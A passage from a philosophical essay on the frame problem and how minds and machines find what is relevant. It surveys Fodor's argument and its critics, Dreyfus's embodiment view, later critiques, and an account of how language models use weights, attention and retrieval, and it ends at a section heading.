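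The fridgeon is a less serious obstacle to building a machine than it looks. Shanahan has pointed out that logic can represent the effect of the switch concisely. One rule is enough: a particle is a fridgeon if and only if the fridge is on. A program with this rule changes a single entry when someone flips the switch, and works out whether a particular particle is a fridgeon only if the question comes up. Fodor could answer that a designer had to know not to store the fridgeons one by one, and he would be right that nobody has a general principle for such choices. But people expect emeralds to stay green without having such a principle. The fridgeon leaves open where a machine would get its concepts if no designer supplied them, but it doesn't show that a machine cannot have suitable ones.

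### Whether the search is too large

Susan Schneider, a philosopher who defends the computational theory of mind, separates two complaints in Fodor's 2000 book. The first concerns properties that depend on a whole plan or set of beliefs, and in *Yes, it does* she argues that it is not a problem at all. The second is the relevance problem, which she considers a serious research issue but no reason to expect cognitive science to fail.

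A simple example supports her verdict on the first complaint. A program can take the sentence about the ferry and a written plan for the weekend, and count how many steps of the plan now fail. The program still responds only to the form of symbols, but those symbols now include the plan. Premises 2 and 3 cause trouble only if the program needs everything the thinker believes as input, and then the objection is about how much computation that takes.

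Shanahan and Baars (2005), in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*, ask whether finding relevant beliefs takes as much computation as Fodor assumed. Computer scientists usually call a task intractable if the time it takes grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Philosophers have not shown that finding relevant beliefs is intractable in this sense. They have mostly pointed out that people have a great many beliefs, but some kinds of search remain fast even in a very large store. A program that keeps its items in an ordered tree and halves the remaining possibilities at each step finds one item among a million in about 20 steps and one among a billion in about 30. Shanahan and Baars also consider whether the difficulty could come from logic, since no procedure can settle every question of what follows from what in standard predicate logic. But that would also affect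 the encapsulated processes, which Fodor considered unproblematic.

The number of subsets does grow exponentially with the number of beliefs, and is already huge for 50. But this counts only against a program that tries every combination, and Fodor has not shown that every program must. In earlier papers that Chow discusses, Samuels argued that a thinker may be able to consult any of its beliefs while consulting only a few on each occasion. Somebody with a telephone can similarly ring any number in the directory and still make only three calls a day. Premise 1 is about which beliefs a thinker might need, and it does not imply that the thinker has to look at all of them.

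### Search engines and the missing query

The philosopher Andy Clark, among others, has used search engines as a counterexample to Fodor. A search for "banana" and "mandolin" returns the pages that mention both, out of several billion, in a fraction of a second. The engine excludes no page in advance, and it has an index, so it doesn't have to read every page for each search. A search can therefore be fast even with access to everything. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which gives this example, explains that it leaves part of Fodor's challenge unanswered, because somebody had to choose the words. The example doesn't show how a thinker works out that bananas and mandolins are relevant to what it is doing.

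An index would have helped Dennett's robot R1. Since it planned to pull the wagon, it could have looked up "wagon" and found the bomb, along with the wagon's colour and number of wheels. It might have got through such a short list in time. McCarthy's woman at the butcher's counter is a harder case, because nothing filed under "steak" mentions airlines. She connects the two through her son, who likes steak and is arriving by plane. But steak also leads to barbecues, cholesterol and Argentina, and she knows hundreds of other things about her son. If each fact leads to 100 others, three steps lead to a million, and an index makes each step faster but doesn't show which steps to take.

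Chow thinks the debate has gone wrong because "the frame problem" covers six different problems, and heuristics solve only some of them. One is to limit how much a thinker considers, and another is to make sure that what it considers is mostly relevant. It is easy to do the first without the second. For example, a thinker that only ever considered the top three items on its shopping list would never run out of time, but those items would be irrelevant to most other tasks. Chow argues that search-engine techniques limit the search and leave the judgement of relevance to people. This slightly understates what real search engines do, since they also rank the pages they find, partly by how other pages link to them. But the links reflect what the people who made them found worth reading, and the query comes from a person too.

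He is just as critical of Fodor's claim that choosing a heuristic starts a regress. A few superficial features of a situation may be enough to trigger a heuristic, or the heuristic may be built in, so that the system follows it without choosing it. Someone who smells smoke looks for a fire without first considering which habit to follow, though such a habit will sometimes misfire. The example shows what is wrong with premise 5. A rule that picks out useful beliefs must reflect what tends to be useful, but the thinker need not have worked this out beforehand. The rule may come from evolution, experience, a programmer or training. Training, for example, shapes the attention mechanism by which a neural network weighs the parts of its input.

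The defenders of heuristics have not supplied a set of heuristics that would find what is relevant. Samuels did not specify any, and the philosopher Peter Carruthers drew on those that the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer studies. Chow objects that most of these suit only choices or estimates between two alternatives that the person knows little about, such as which of two foreign cities is larger. People more often choose among many options, and often among things they know well.

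Chow suggests that people can find relevant knowledge largely because of how they store it. He imagines looking for *The Hound of the Baskervilles* in a bookcase of several hundred books. The search is short if the books are ordered by author and longer if they are ordered by genre. If they are in no order at all, no search method will help much. Likewise, a heuristic brings useful beliefs to mind only if memory already groups things that tend to be relevant together. He sketches a network in which each active idea activates others, depending on how strong the connections are. With such a network, the woman at the butcher's would not have to search through a million facts. The idea of her son's arrival would already be active because he is arriving that afternoon, and the thought of dinner would strengthen it. Chow calls this only a gesture towards a solution, and he admits that nobody understands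 in detail how human memory comes to be so well organised.

### Relevance theory and the global workspace

Two other proposals try to explain how the right information comes up. The first is relevance theory, which the anthropologist Dan Sperber and the linguist Deirdre Wilson developed to explain how people understand one another. In their theory, information is more relevant to a person the more worthwhile conclusions she can draw from it and the less effort it takes to draw them. A hearer considers interpretations in the order they occur to her and stops at the first that is worth the effort. Suppose a man asks his wife whether they should walk to the restaurant, and she answers that her shoes are new. He assumes that she had a reason for mentioning them, and the first one he thinks of, that new shoes hurt, answers his question, so he doesn't go through everything else he knows about shoes.

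This is a solution of sorts to Hamlet's problem, since it includes a rule for when to stop. It works well in conversation because the speaker has already selected something relevant for the hearer. R1 had no such help, because nobody mentioned the bomb to it when it was about to pull the wagon. In *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, Sperber and Wilson (1996) concede to two critics that the theory does not solve the frame problem as Fodor defines it, though they think the critics take his definition too seriously. They replace it with the more manageable question of how a mind that cannot know in advance what will be relevant can have expectations of relevance that are better than arbitrary. Outside conversation, though, a thinker who follows the easiest path will find what matters only if her memory makes useful things easy to recall, so the theory seems to need the kind of organisation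 Chow describes.

The other proposal, from Shanahan and Baars, is to change the machine's architecture. They base it on *global workspace theory*, which Baars proposed in the 1980s as an account of consciousness. Many specialised processes run at the same time and compete for access to a shared workspace. The system then broadcasts the winner's information to all the others, which may respond with information of their own. Shanahan and Baars, who call the design of Dennett's robot "absurd", suspect that Fodor, like Dennett in his story, had in mind a single central process that works through a list of possibilities one by one.

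To interpret an inkblot, a central process would have to compare it with a face, then a butterfly, and so on until it happened to try an elephant. In a global workspace, one process constantly checks for elephant shapes and becomes active when a blot resembles one, so nothing else has to start that check. A design like this would avoid R2D1's mistake, because the system never lists the things it is ignoring.

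Shanahan and Baars cite brain-imaging experiments in support of the theory. In one, words that people consciously saw activated wide areas of the brain, while the same words, masked so that people did not notice them, activated only the visual areas for words. This is some evidence that consciousness involves broadcasting, but much weaker evidence that the brain uses broadcasting to find what is relevant.

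The theory also has to explain how the right process wins. Shanahan and Baars mention a version in which each process assigns a value to its own relevance and the highest value wins. The elephant process can do this from the shape of the blot alone. This is harder for a process that deals with flight times, which has no such visual cue at the butcher's counter. Broadcasting may help, because the flight process can respond to the son's visit once it is in the workspace. But the values still have to be about right, or a process concerned with cholesterol will win instead. The proposal makes the search parallel but doesn't explain how the processes would arrive at good values.

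Shanahan and Baars test their proposal on analogy, which Fodor considered the purest case of isotropy because it connects subjects that nobody thought were related. The hard part is retrieval, which means finding a stored case worth comparing with the present one. For a retrieval program called ARCS, the work grows at worst with n²m⁴, where n is the number of stored cases and m is the number of statements in the largest case. This is not exponential, but a memory with a thousand times as many cases could need a million times as much work. Shanahan and Baars admit that ARCS therefore gives their argument only modest support, since the frame problem concerns very large n. Another program, MAC/FAC, first applies a quick, crude filter to all the cases and then compares the few survivors carefully, so it never finds a good analogy that the filter rejects.

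Carruthers, in *On Fodor's Problem*, proposes a different architecture, in which sentences of ordinary language combine the results of separate mental modules. A "supposer" creates new sentences, and the thinker assesses them with principles that people already use to judge what others tell them. He claims that this could be implemented tractably. Like the global workspace, it is a sketch of how a computational mind might be flexible. Fodor saw no prospect of such an account, so even a sketch is evidence against his view, though a working system would be much stronger evidence.

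### Whether people solve the problem

All these replies accept that people find what is relevant and try to explain how a computation could do the same. Chow questions how well people do it. He argues that they do not solve the most demanding form of the problem, which concerns *objective relevance*. One thing is objectively relevant to another if a difference in the first would have made a difference to the second, whether or not anybody knows it. The motion of falling objects on Earth was relevant to the motion of the planets long before Newton noticed. For all anyone knows, the number of hairs on Caesar's head on the day he died is relevant to the economy over the next five years. Nobody can be sure of having considered everything that is relevant in this sense. People don't try to in everyday life, and it takes teams of scientists many years to attempt it. Chow adds that what comes to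 mind in everyday life must still often be objectively relevant, or people would not get on as well as they do.

Fodor would not have liked the contrast between everyday thought and science. He held that scientific discovery is higher thinking "writ large", and he used science to show that any belief may bear on any other. Steven Pinker, whose computational account of the mind Fodor had attacked, answers in *So how does the mind work* that science is the wrong standard. Scientists have produced their results together over millennia, while common sense gets one person through the day. If we compare computers with what one person achieves in a day, Pinker suggests, the gap Fodor saw may be an illusion. A dissertation, *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason*, similarly finds that Fodor's argument depends on a norm of rationality that nobody can satisfy, and proposes to replace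 it with one that people could meet, at least in principle.

Another dissertation, *Contra Isotropy*, questions the first premise, arguing that isotropy conflicts with how people ordinarily judge relevance and with well-established scientific methods. A detective who suspects the butler does not consult the tide tables unless there is some sign that the sea was involved. This is consistent with isotropy, which is only the claim that the tides might matter. But a thinker with limited time needs to know what is likely to matter, and that cannot be worked out from isotropy alone.

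These criticisms fit an older idea, *bounded rationality*. In the 1950s the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon argued that people with limited time and knowledge *satisfice*, which means that they set a standard and stop searching when an option meets it, rather than looking for the best one. McDermott used the same idea against the philosophers' frame problem in 1987. People often fail to foresee the consequences of their actions even when they have all the information they need, as every novice chess player discovers. A machine that sometimes jumps to conclusions is no worse than we are in this respect, so its judgments of relevance only need to be good enough. Samuels added, in a passage that Chow quotes, that people may well fail exactly where a computational theory predicts, when they would have to consult too many of their beliefs.

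Fodor replied that this does not explain how people draw the boundary. A limit on what a thinker considers helps only if the useful beliefs fall inside it, and he argued that people succeed too often to be placing their limits by luck: "Witness our not all being dead", he remarked in 2008. Chow rejects Fodor's own arguments against heuristics but accepts this point. He says that the instruction "stop when the result is good enough" is empty until someone explains how the thinker sets the standard and recognises when it has been met.

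I think the rejoinder justifies asking for an explanation but doesn't successfully defend the impossibility claim. Fodor's case for that claim depends on people doing something that no computation can do. If people only approximate it, and miss things, a computation that approximates it equally well would be enough, and none of the five premises rules one out. Fodor was right, though, that nobody had described such a computation in detail.

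### What each side implies for AI

If Fodor is right, no computer program will have common sense in an open-ended environment. Faster hardware would not help much, since each added belief doubles the number of combinations. Programs could still be excellent at chess and other closed tasks, and they could look competent in open ones if people selected their information. Shanahan and Baars report an argument that the frame problem is just as much an issue for neural networks if their thought is to be systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that Ann loves Bob can also think that Bob loves Ann. But Fodor's conclusion would not rule out a machine with common sense that copied whatever non-computational process the brain uses.

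If his critics are right, machines can be better or worse at finding what is relevant, and designers can improve them by changing how they store knowledge, what triggers a search and when the search stops. Designers should not expect to eliminate mistakes, because a system that stops searching when it has found enough gets no signal that it has missed something. A robot could leave the bomb on the wagon and proceed as if it had checked.

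Fodor's view also implies that a program should become slower or less accurate at finding what matters as it learns more, because it has more to search and no better way of searching it. On Chow's view, the program could become better at this, provided the new knowledge is well organised, just as a person who has worked in a kitchen for years knows far more about kitchens than a beginner and notices sooner that a pan handle is sticking out over the edge of the stove.

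## The view that human flexibility depends on a body, skills and needs

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, argued that people seldom have to select the relevant facts, because a skilled person sees a situation in which some things already matter. An experienced cook, for example, notices the pan handle without going through what she knows about pans. Dreyfus thought most human intelligence is like this, and that such skill takes a body, practice and needs of one's own. In his view, a machine without them would not cope with the everyday world as people do, however many facts it stored.

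### Frames for choosing frames

Marvin Minsky, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, once expected that a few million facts about objects and their functions would give a computer common sense. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed and How Fixing it Would Require Making it More Heideggerian* (2007), Dreyfus recalls thinking that the real problem was knowing which facts were relevant in a given situation.

Minsky's answer was to group facts by typical situation. He called each group a *frame*, a different sense of the word from that in "frame axiom". The frame for a child's birthday party would hold the features such parties always have and default assumptions, such as that there will be a cake.

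A program with this frame still has to recognise that it is at a birthday party. It can do this only by using the relevant features of the scene, but which features are relevant depends on the kind of scene. Candles on a cake suggest a birthday, but candles on the kitchen table suggest a power cut if the fridge is silent. If the program uses another frame to decide to check the fridge, it needs a way to choose that frame, and so on. Dreyfus took this regress as a sign that something was wrong with the whole approach. Adding frames would not help, because the program would then have more of them to choose from.

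If this argument about behaviour is right, programs built from frames will fail outside *micro-worlds* such as the blocks world. A frame-based program that reliably picked the right frame in unfamiliar homes and offices would refute the argument, but according to Dreyfus nobody managed to extend the micro-world programs that far. However, the regress affects only a system that consults a stored description at every step. It stops if something in the scene triggers a response directly, as the smell of smoke can, and Dreyfus thought people escape it in roughly this way.

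### Seeing what matters

His account of how they do so comes from Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, two philosophers who described everyday experience. As someone learns her way around a city, its streets come to look different to her, and she does not have to build up a list of facts about them. If she takes a wrong turning, she learns to tell apart two corners that used to look alike. Merleau-Ponty called this feedback between experience and perception the *intentional arc*.

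In Dreyfus's best example, a teacher ignores the chalk dust in the corners of a classroom but attends to the chalk marks on the blackboard. If the room gets too warm, he feels drawn to open the windows. He takes for granted that writing on the board will not affect the windows, even if he writes "open windows". He responds to a change only if such changes have mattered before, and he checks only what experience suggests may have changed with it. In effect, he applies the law of inertia and knows the exceptions from experience, without anyone having to list them.

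It is harder to explain how something outside the current activity becomes relevant. Dreyfus had given the example of a racing bet in an earlier book. A bettor usually considers the horse's age and past performance, the jockey and the competition, but occasionally the deciding fact is that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. People can see that such a fact matters when they come across it. Dreyfus wrote that this ability "seems magical", since anything can be relevant to anything else, and Fodor later took up the remark.

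By 2007 Dreyfus no longer found it mysterious how people notice what is relevant. He suggested that situations that have mattered in the past stay on the margin of our experience and draw our attention when they might matter again. This explanation fits the example of the warm classroom better than the example of the goldenrod. A bettor who has never dealt with an allergic horse has no such situation to remember, so she has to connect what she knows about hay fever with what she knows about racing.

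### Brooks's robots and Freeman's rabbits

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, seemed to have built something close to what Dreyfus had in mind. In 1986 he criticised robots that planned their movements from a stored description of the world. His own robots continually consulted their sensors instead, so they didn't depend on a description that would go out of date when someone moved a chair. Brooks later said that his simulated robot could handle the frame problem because it was "using the world as its own model".

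Dreyfus thought the robots avoided the problem instead of solving it. They responded to a few fixed features that their sensors could detect, whatever the context, so their designer had settled in advance what could be relevant. An R1 built this way would have reacted to the bomb only if somebody had given it a bomb detector and a response to go with it. Dreyfus made a similar complaint about Pengi, a program by Phil Agre and David Chapman that played a computer game in which penguins kick blocks of ice. Pengi classified things by their role in the game, such as a block close enough to kick, but a rule fixed its response to each role, and it learned nothing from playing.

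Dreyfus also did not believe that researchers could get from insect-like robots to human intelligence by adding a little at a time. Brooks and Dennett had joined a project to build Cog, a humanoid robot that was supposed to speak, coordinate its eyes and hands, and protect itself. Dreyfus says that Cog achieved none of its goals and ended up in a museum. Dennett told him that there had been progress on all of them, and blamed a lack of graduate students for its being slower than expected. Dreyfus's brother Stuart once compared this sort of optimism to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards flight to the moon.

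Dreyfus had more hope for a model by the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who had spent years recording brain activity in alert, moving rabbits. A hungry rabbit sniffs around until it finds, say, a carrot. The better the carrot satisfies its need, the more the connections between its neurons then strengthen. When the rabbit next meets a similar smell, activity across its whole olfactory bulb, which processes smell, settles into a characteristic pattern, much as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl from wherever it starts. Freeman calls such a resting pattern an *attractor*. On his account, the pattern reflects what the smell means for the rabbit and readies it to eat, without the brain first having to identify a carrot and then look up what carrots are for.

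Freeman also found that when a rabbit learns a new smell, all its other patterns shift a little. He contrasted this with computer memory, in which each item has its own address and adding a new item leaves the old ones unchanged. Dreyfus saw this as a way for all of an animal's past to affect what it perceives now, without a search for the relevant memory.

Wheeler, whose 2005 book Dreyfus was reviewing, agreed that direct causal contact with the environment plays a part in intelligent action, but he kept a role for internal representations closely tied to particular actions. Dreyfus replied that a system with many such representations must still find the relevant ones, and that Wheeler had therefore brought the relevance problem back.

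Freeman's recordings are evidence about how rabbits perceive. Dreyfus's extension of them to a bettor who thinks of an allergy is conjecture, and Freeman did not claim to know in detail how learning produces the attractors. Dreyfus welcomed the fact that Freeman had programmed his model on a digital computer, so his objection was to stored descriptions rather than to computers as such. But he still thought that a program would need a detailed model of a body and motives like ours to "learn to act intelligently in our world", and that nobody would ever build such a model. The rabbit's patterns depend on its being hungry, and things matter to people because of their needs, their size, the way they move and the culture they grew up in.

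### What a neural network would have to share with us

An artificial neural network also spreads what it learns over many connections. In another paper, Dreyfus wrote that simulated networks show crucial structural features of the intentional arc. A trained network responds to a scene without first choosing a description of it, so the regress of frames does not arise, and any shortfall compared with people must have another cause.

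Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus proposed the version of this view that applies to today's learned systems in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), which was fairly sympathetic to neural networks. They suggested that common sense may consist of know-how, meaning knowledge of what to do in a vast number of special cases. A child who plays with liquids and solids every day for several years may learn how they typically behave without learning any theory of them, and perhaps there is no theory to learn. That would explain why researchers found everyday physics so hard to write down, and a network that learns from examples might succeed where they had failed.

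The brothers worried about generalisation. A network has to treat new cases of the same type in the same way, so it needs some standard for what counts as the same type. Intelligence tests ask people to continue sequences such as 2, 4, 8. Most people say 16, though 14 is just as defensible, since the gaps could be growing by two each time. People agree because they share a sense of what is simple and reasonable. A network that answers 14 has generalised by a different standard, without making a logical error.

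Designers can restrict a network to generalisations they consider sensible, but the brothers argued that it then has only the intelligence its designers built in for one context, and lacks the common sense to adapt to others. To generalise as we do, a network might need the brain's size, architecture and initial connections. If it is to learn from its own experience, it must also share our needs, desires and emotions, and have a humanlike body that is vulnerable to injury.

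This is a claim about behaviour, so a network that generalised sensibly without a body would count against it. Language models are networks of this kind. They learn mostly from text and have no bodies, yet they answer a wide range of everyday questions about spilt drinks and birthday parties, including many that nobody had put in those words before. The brothers' condition was about a network that learns from its own experience, whereas a language model learns from what people wrote about theirs. Because people wrote about what hurt, what they wanted and what struck them as odd, the text contains their sense of which things are alike, and a model can pick it up without having felt anything. Bodies and needs may have been necessary to create this knowledge, but not every system that acquires it later has to have them.

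A defender of the Dreyfuses can point out that people leave much of common sense out of what they write. Few people have described how tightly they hold a paper cup, for example. On this narrower version of the view, a model without a body should do worst on grip, balance and timing, and in situations unlike any that people have written about. This prediction is reasonable and testable. But the narrower view concedes a good deal, because the Dreyfuses doubted that such a network would share our sense of what is reasonable at all.

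### Dinner invitations

Later critics argued that the problem lies in computation itself, in which case better training would not remove it. Miracchi (2020), in *Updating the Frame Problem for AI Research*, considers the rule of politeness that you should not show up empty-handed when a colleague invites you to dinner. The invitation may come by email or in conversation, in many different wordings, and the gift may be wine, flowers or a toy for the colleague's child. The same words may not be an invitation, for example if the colleague is also a close friend who wants advice on how to invite somebody else, and a bottle of wine is not a gift if you bought it on the way and mean to keep it.

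Her argument has three steps:

1. A person who follows this rule is responding to what the words mean, and meaning is a relation between the person and the world outside her.
2. As Fodor also held, a computation responds only to the form of its input, which one can specify without mentioning the outside world.
3. No particular set of inputs corresponds to "invitation" and no particular set of outputs to "gift", so no formal rule matches the rule about meaning.

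Miracchi concluded that a computation can only imitate sensitivity to meaning, and only when the body and the environment are tightly controlled. She thought this explained why the AI systems of her time were brittle and transferred poorly to new problems.

The conclusion concerns both understanding and behaviour, and language models are evidence against the part about behaviour. They can usually tell an invitation from a request for help with wording one, if the rest of the conversation would make the difference clear to a human reader. Miracchi's example shows that no short rule can identify an invitation from the form of the words, but a computation still might, because a large network can respond to combinations of cues that nobody could write out as a rule. People depend on cues too, and the guest has only the words, the setting and what she remembers about her colleague to go on.

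Miracchi leaves open the possibility that machines could solve the problem. She compares intelligence with the way an animal keeps its temperature steady, which depends on many mechanisms working together in a particular body and environment. Computation, a body and an environment might similarly combine to produce a system that is sensitive to meaning. Her design proposal is to start with simple robots and gradually make them more capable. If a system without a body behaves well, her only remaining objection is that it does not really respond to meaning. No behaviour could settle whether it does, but a person who only wants to know whether the system will remember the wine does not need to know.

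### Uses that nobody can list

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, go further and claim that no algorithm can achieve true general AI, even in a robot. They start from *affordances*, which are the opportunities and obstacles that an environment offers an agent. A step affords climbing, for instance, and a locked door prevents entry. Their argument runs as follows:

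1. General intelligence includes improvising, which means finding new uses for things. Somebody might stop a leak in the ceiling with a cork, a waxed rag and some duct tape.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance. An engine block can power a car, form the chassis of a tractor, hold down papers, store wine bottles in its cylinders or crack a coconut on one of its corners.
3. One cannot deduce one use from another. Nothing about holding down papers implies cracking coconuts.
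4. An algorithm works by deduction from categories and properties that somebody has defined for it.
5. An algorithm therefore cannot discover a use that its categories do not already imply.

They imagine a robot that has to open coconuts and has only an engine block, which it uses as a paperweight. While moving at random, the robot might bump into the block and register that the block is hard and sharp. But it has no reason to look for those properties, and if the solution takes several steps, none of which brings visible progress, the robot will succeed only by luck.

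Step 5 rules out less than it seems to. One use of an object does not follow from another, but a use can follow from the object's properties, even if nobody has listed that use. Roli and colleagues grant that a planning program could find the coconut solution if it had three facts: the engine block has hard, sharp corners, hitting a breakable object against such corners breaks it, and coconuts are breakable. None of these facts is about using an engine block as a nutcracker. Similarly, a pocket calculator adds numbers that nobody has added before without containing a list of sums.

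Somebody still has to supply the properties, which seriously limits a hand-written program. Roli and colleagues think that machine learning has the same limitation, because designers choose the variables in the data and the goal of training. But a network can form categories that its designer did not choose. Geoffrey Hinton trained a network on family relationships, and Dreyfus and Dreyfus noted that most of its internal units matched no feature that people could name. A language model's variables are pieces of text, and text can describe a use that nobody has yet thought of. People also make discoveries through a fixed form of input, since human eyes contain only a few types of light-sensitive cell.

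They also argue that an AI system is not really an agent, because its inputs determine its outputs and nothing it does arises from the history of its internal organisation. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, replied that language models have gigabytes of such history in their *weights*, the connection strengths that training produces, and more in the context window. This reply correctly answers the claim as worded, because two models with different training will respond differently to the same question.

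Roli and colleagues hold that some behaviours of organisms are not computable, so their view can in principle be tested. A tester could give people and machines a practical problem to solve with objects that no training text mentions together, and compare the results. The coconut is no longer suitable, since their article describes it. However, Roli and colleagues may not accept a machine's success as evidence. In Avida, a computer simulation of evolution, some digital organisms came to feed off others. They discount such results because the possibility was implicit in the program from the start. By that standard one could discount anything an algorithm does, and their claim would no longer predict any difference in behaviour.

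### Relevance and staying alive

The argument from history rests on a stronger idea, that a living thing continually makes and repairs itself, unlike a set of weights. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) argues that living things can set their own goals because they do this. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to relevance in *Naturalizing relevance realization*.

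Jaeger and colleagues distinguish small worlds from large ones. An algorithm operates in a *small world*, where somebody has already defined every problem. An organism lives in a *large world*, where useful cues are scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading. Before it can reason about anything, it has to turn an ill-defined situation into a definite problem. They call this *relevance realization* and believe that even bacteria do it. The organism balances competing strategies against each other and switches between them as circumstances change, as when a foraging animal either stays where it has found food or looks elsewhere. Jaeger and colleagues compare relevance with evolutionary fitness, in that no fact is relevant in every situation, just as no trait makes an animal fit in every environment.

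In their view, what is relevant to an organism depends on its goals, and it has goals because it will die if it stops maintaining itself. An algorithm has only the goals people give it, and nothing is good or bad for it. They infer that an algorithm never encounters the problem of relevance and cannot solve it. They add that no algorithm can fully capture the process in organisms, because its parts shape one another. An organism's goals affect which opportunities it has, those opportunities affect what it does, and what it does can change its goals.

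An online review of *Naturalizing relevance realization* objects that this argument assumes a classical notion of computation and leaves out unconventional kinds of information processing. That may matter for the theory of life, but it makes little difference to current AI systems, which run on ordinary digital computers. Jaeger and colleagues themselves say that an algorithm can simulate aspects of what organisms do, although the simulation is not the real process. This point is more useful for judging current systems, because some simulations produce results as usable as those of the real process. A program that simulates a bookkeeper, for example, can produce good accounts. If finding what is relevant is like bookkeeping in this way, a good enough simulation will do for practical purposes, even if it lacks understanding.

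The inference from goals is also doubtful, because a goal assigned by someone else is enough to make some facts relevant and others not. R1's designers gave it the task of fending for itself, and the bomb on the wagon is as relevant to that task as it would be if R1 had chosen the task itself.

Living things may have an advantage in deciding what to treat as a problem. The notes to *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger*, an episode of the podcast Brain Inspired, present this ability as a fundamental difference between organisms and AI. Suppose a household robot has been asked to sort the post, and smoke starts to come under the door. The smoke has no bearing on which letters go where, but a person would drop them at once, partly because she doesn't want to burn. A robot might do the same because it has learned what people care about, or it might go on sorting. If robots kept missing such problems, and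 training on human behaviour made little difference, this would be evidence that having a life to protect matters for behaviour. Evidence that learned concerns are enough would be robots noticing the smoke about as often as people do.

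## The view that learning from data removes the problem

On this view, the problem arose because programmers tried to write down what is relevant to what, and a system that learns this from examples avoids it. A robot that has learned what people care about could drop the post when smoke comes under the door. Its program would contain no definition of relevance, and perhaps it doesn't need one. Children similarly learn to speak grammatically long before they can state a rule of grammar.

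Fodor argued that a rule of thumb for narrowing a search must already reflect knowledge of what is relevant. An advocate of learning can agree and add that training supplies this knowledge. Language models are the strongest evidence for this view, since they answer questions about almost anything and nobody wrote rules for them about what is relevant.

### Everyday knowledge in the weights

A language model is in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers called weights, often more than a hundred billion of them. Its input is a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and its output is a probability for each token that might come next. During training, a program compares the prediction with the token that actually came next, then changes the weights slightly to make that token more probable in that context and the others less probable (Coelho Mollo and Millière, *The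 Vector Grounding Problem*, 2023). It repeats this over a body of text that is often trillions of words long.

A model could get common sense this way even though people rarely state it, because what they write depends on it. Suppose a story contains the words "She dropped the egg on the kitchen floor and went to fetch a". The next word is much more likely to be "cloth" than "hammer", though the story never mentions that eggs break or are wet inside. If the egg was hard-boiled, "cloth" becomes less likely. A model can predict such words well only if its weights somehow reflect how eggs behave.

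A language model's knowledge is encoded in its weights rather than in a list of sentences. The model represents each token as a *vector*, a long list of numbers, and Coelho Mollo and Millière explain that words used in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. What the model has learned about spilt milk can therefore carry over to spilt juice. To predict "cloth" after a sentence about spilt milk, the model does not have to search through facts such as that eggs break, because the weights that make "cloth" likely are already part of the calculation. A network of a given size takes the same time to process a token however much it has learned. This is a problem for Fodor's view, which implies that a program with more knowledge should take longer to search it or search it less well.

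A sceptic may suspect that the model only repeats what it has seen. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each remark in a giant database of possible exchanges. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, their survey of the debate, Millière and Buckner (2026) reply that language models memorise some passages word for word, but can memorise only a limited amount and also produce text that is not in their training data.

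### How attention weighs the context

The weights store what is usually true. Nearly all current language models connect this with the case at hand through *attention*, the central mechanism of a network design called the transformer. For each token, attention combines information from the tokens in the context window, with more influence from those most relevant to that token. In models that generate text, it can use only the token itself and earlier tokens.

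The calculation is short. The model multiplies the current token's vector by a table of numbers to get a *query* q. In the same way, it gets a *key* kᵢ and a *value* vᵢ for every token i that the current one can draw on. It scores each of these tokens by how well its key matches the query:

sᵢ = (q · kᵢ) / √d

Here q · kᵢ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and d is the number of entries, so dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing merely because the vectors are long. The model then turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1, and uses these to mix the values:

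wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

result = w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ

Suppose the input describes the room in Dennett's story: the bomb is on the wagon, the wagon has wooden wheels, the walls are red, and the robot now pulls the wagon out. When the model reaches the last mention of the wagon, it might give three of the earlier words these scores (the numbers are invented, and the other words are left out for simplicity):

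| Earlier word | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| bomb | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| wheels | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| walls | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The exponentials add up to 11.11, and dividing each by this total gives the weights. At this step, "bomb" has two thirds of the total weight in the update to "wagon". If the robot had come in with a tin of paint instead, the word "paint" would have produced a different query, and "walls" could have had the highest score.

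These scores depend on the tables that produce queries, keys and values. Training sets those tables along with all the other weights, so nobody chooses the scores. A model runs many such calculations, called *attention heads*, side by side in each of its many layers. Millière and Buckner report that different heads can specialise in different relationships, such as that between a verb and its subject.

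The layers also help with facts that matter only in combination, like those that linked a football result to the beer in a friend's fridge. One layer can combine the team's victory with the friend's habit of drinking when it wins, and a later layer can connect the drinking to the fridge, so the model doesn't have to test every subset of facts.

Attention does resemble R2D1 in that it scores irrelevant tokens as well as relevant ones. But R2D1 had to deduce each implication before it could dismiss it, and the implications were endless. Attention does one small multiplication for each pair of tokens. A thousand tokens make a million pairs and a million tokens make a trillion, or about half as many if each token draws only on earlier ones. Long inputs therefore take a lot of computation, but the number of pairs is still far smaller than the 2¹⁰⁰ subsets of a hundred beliefs.

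### Facts that the first pass misses

McCarthy's woman at the butcher's counter needs more than one step to get from steak to airlines. A model can take such steps by writing them down, because it produces text one token at a time, adding each one to the input for the next. If it writes "her son is coming to dinner" and then "he is arriving by plane", the word "plane" becomes part of the input, and the model can then use whatever its weights associate with planes, including delays. A fact only weakly connected to the original question may be strongly connected to an intermediate step.

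Developers noticed early on that adding "let's think step by step" to a question made models more accurate on problems with several steps. Many current models have been trained further to reason this way, so they do it without the phrase.

*Retrieval* brings in facts that are in neither the model's weights nor its context window. In a common version, a program converts the question and each passage in a document collection into vectors, then copies the passages whose vectors are most similar to the question's into the context window. An agent can also write a search query, read the results and write another. This fills part of the gap in the reply to Fodor that appealed to search engines, since a person using a search engine still had to choose the words. The agent can choose "arrival time" and the flight number itself, but only if it has already thought of the flight.

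### What this answers in Fodor's argument

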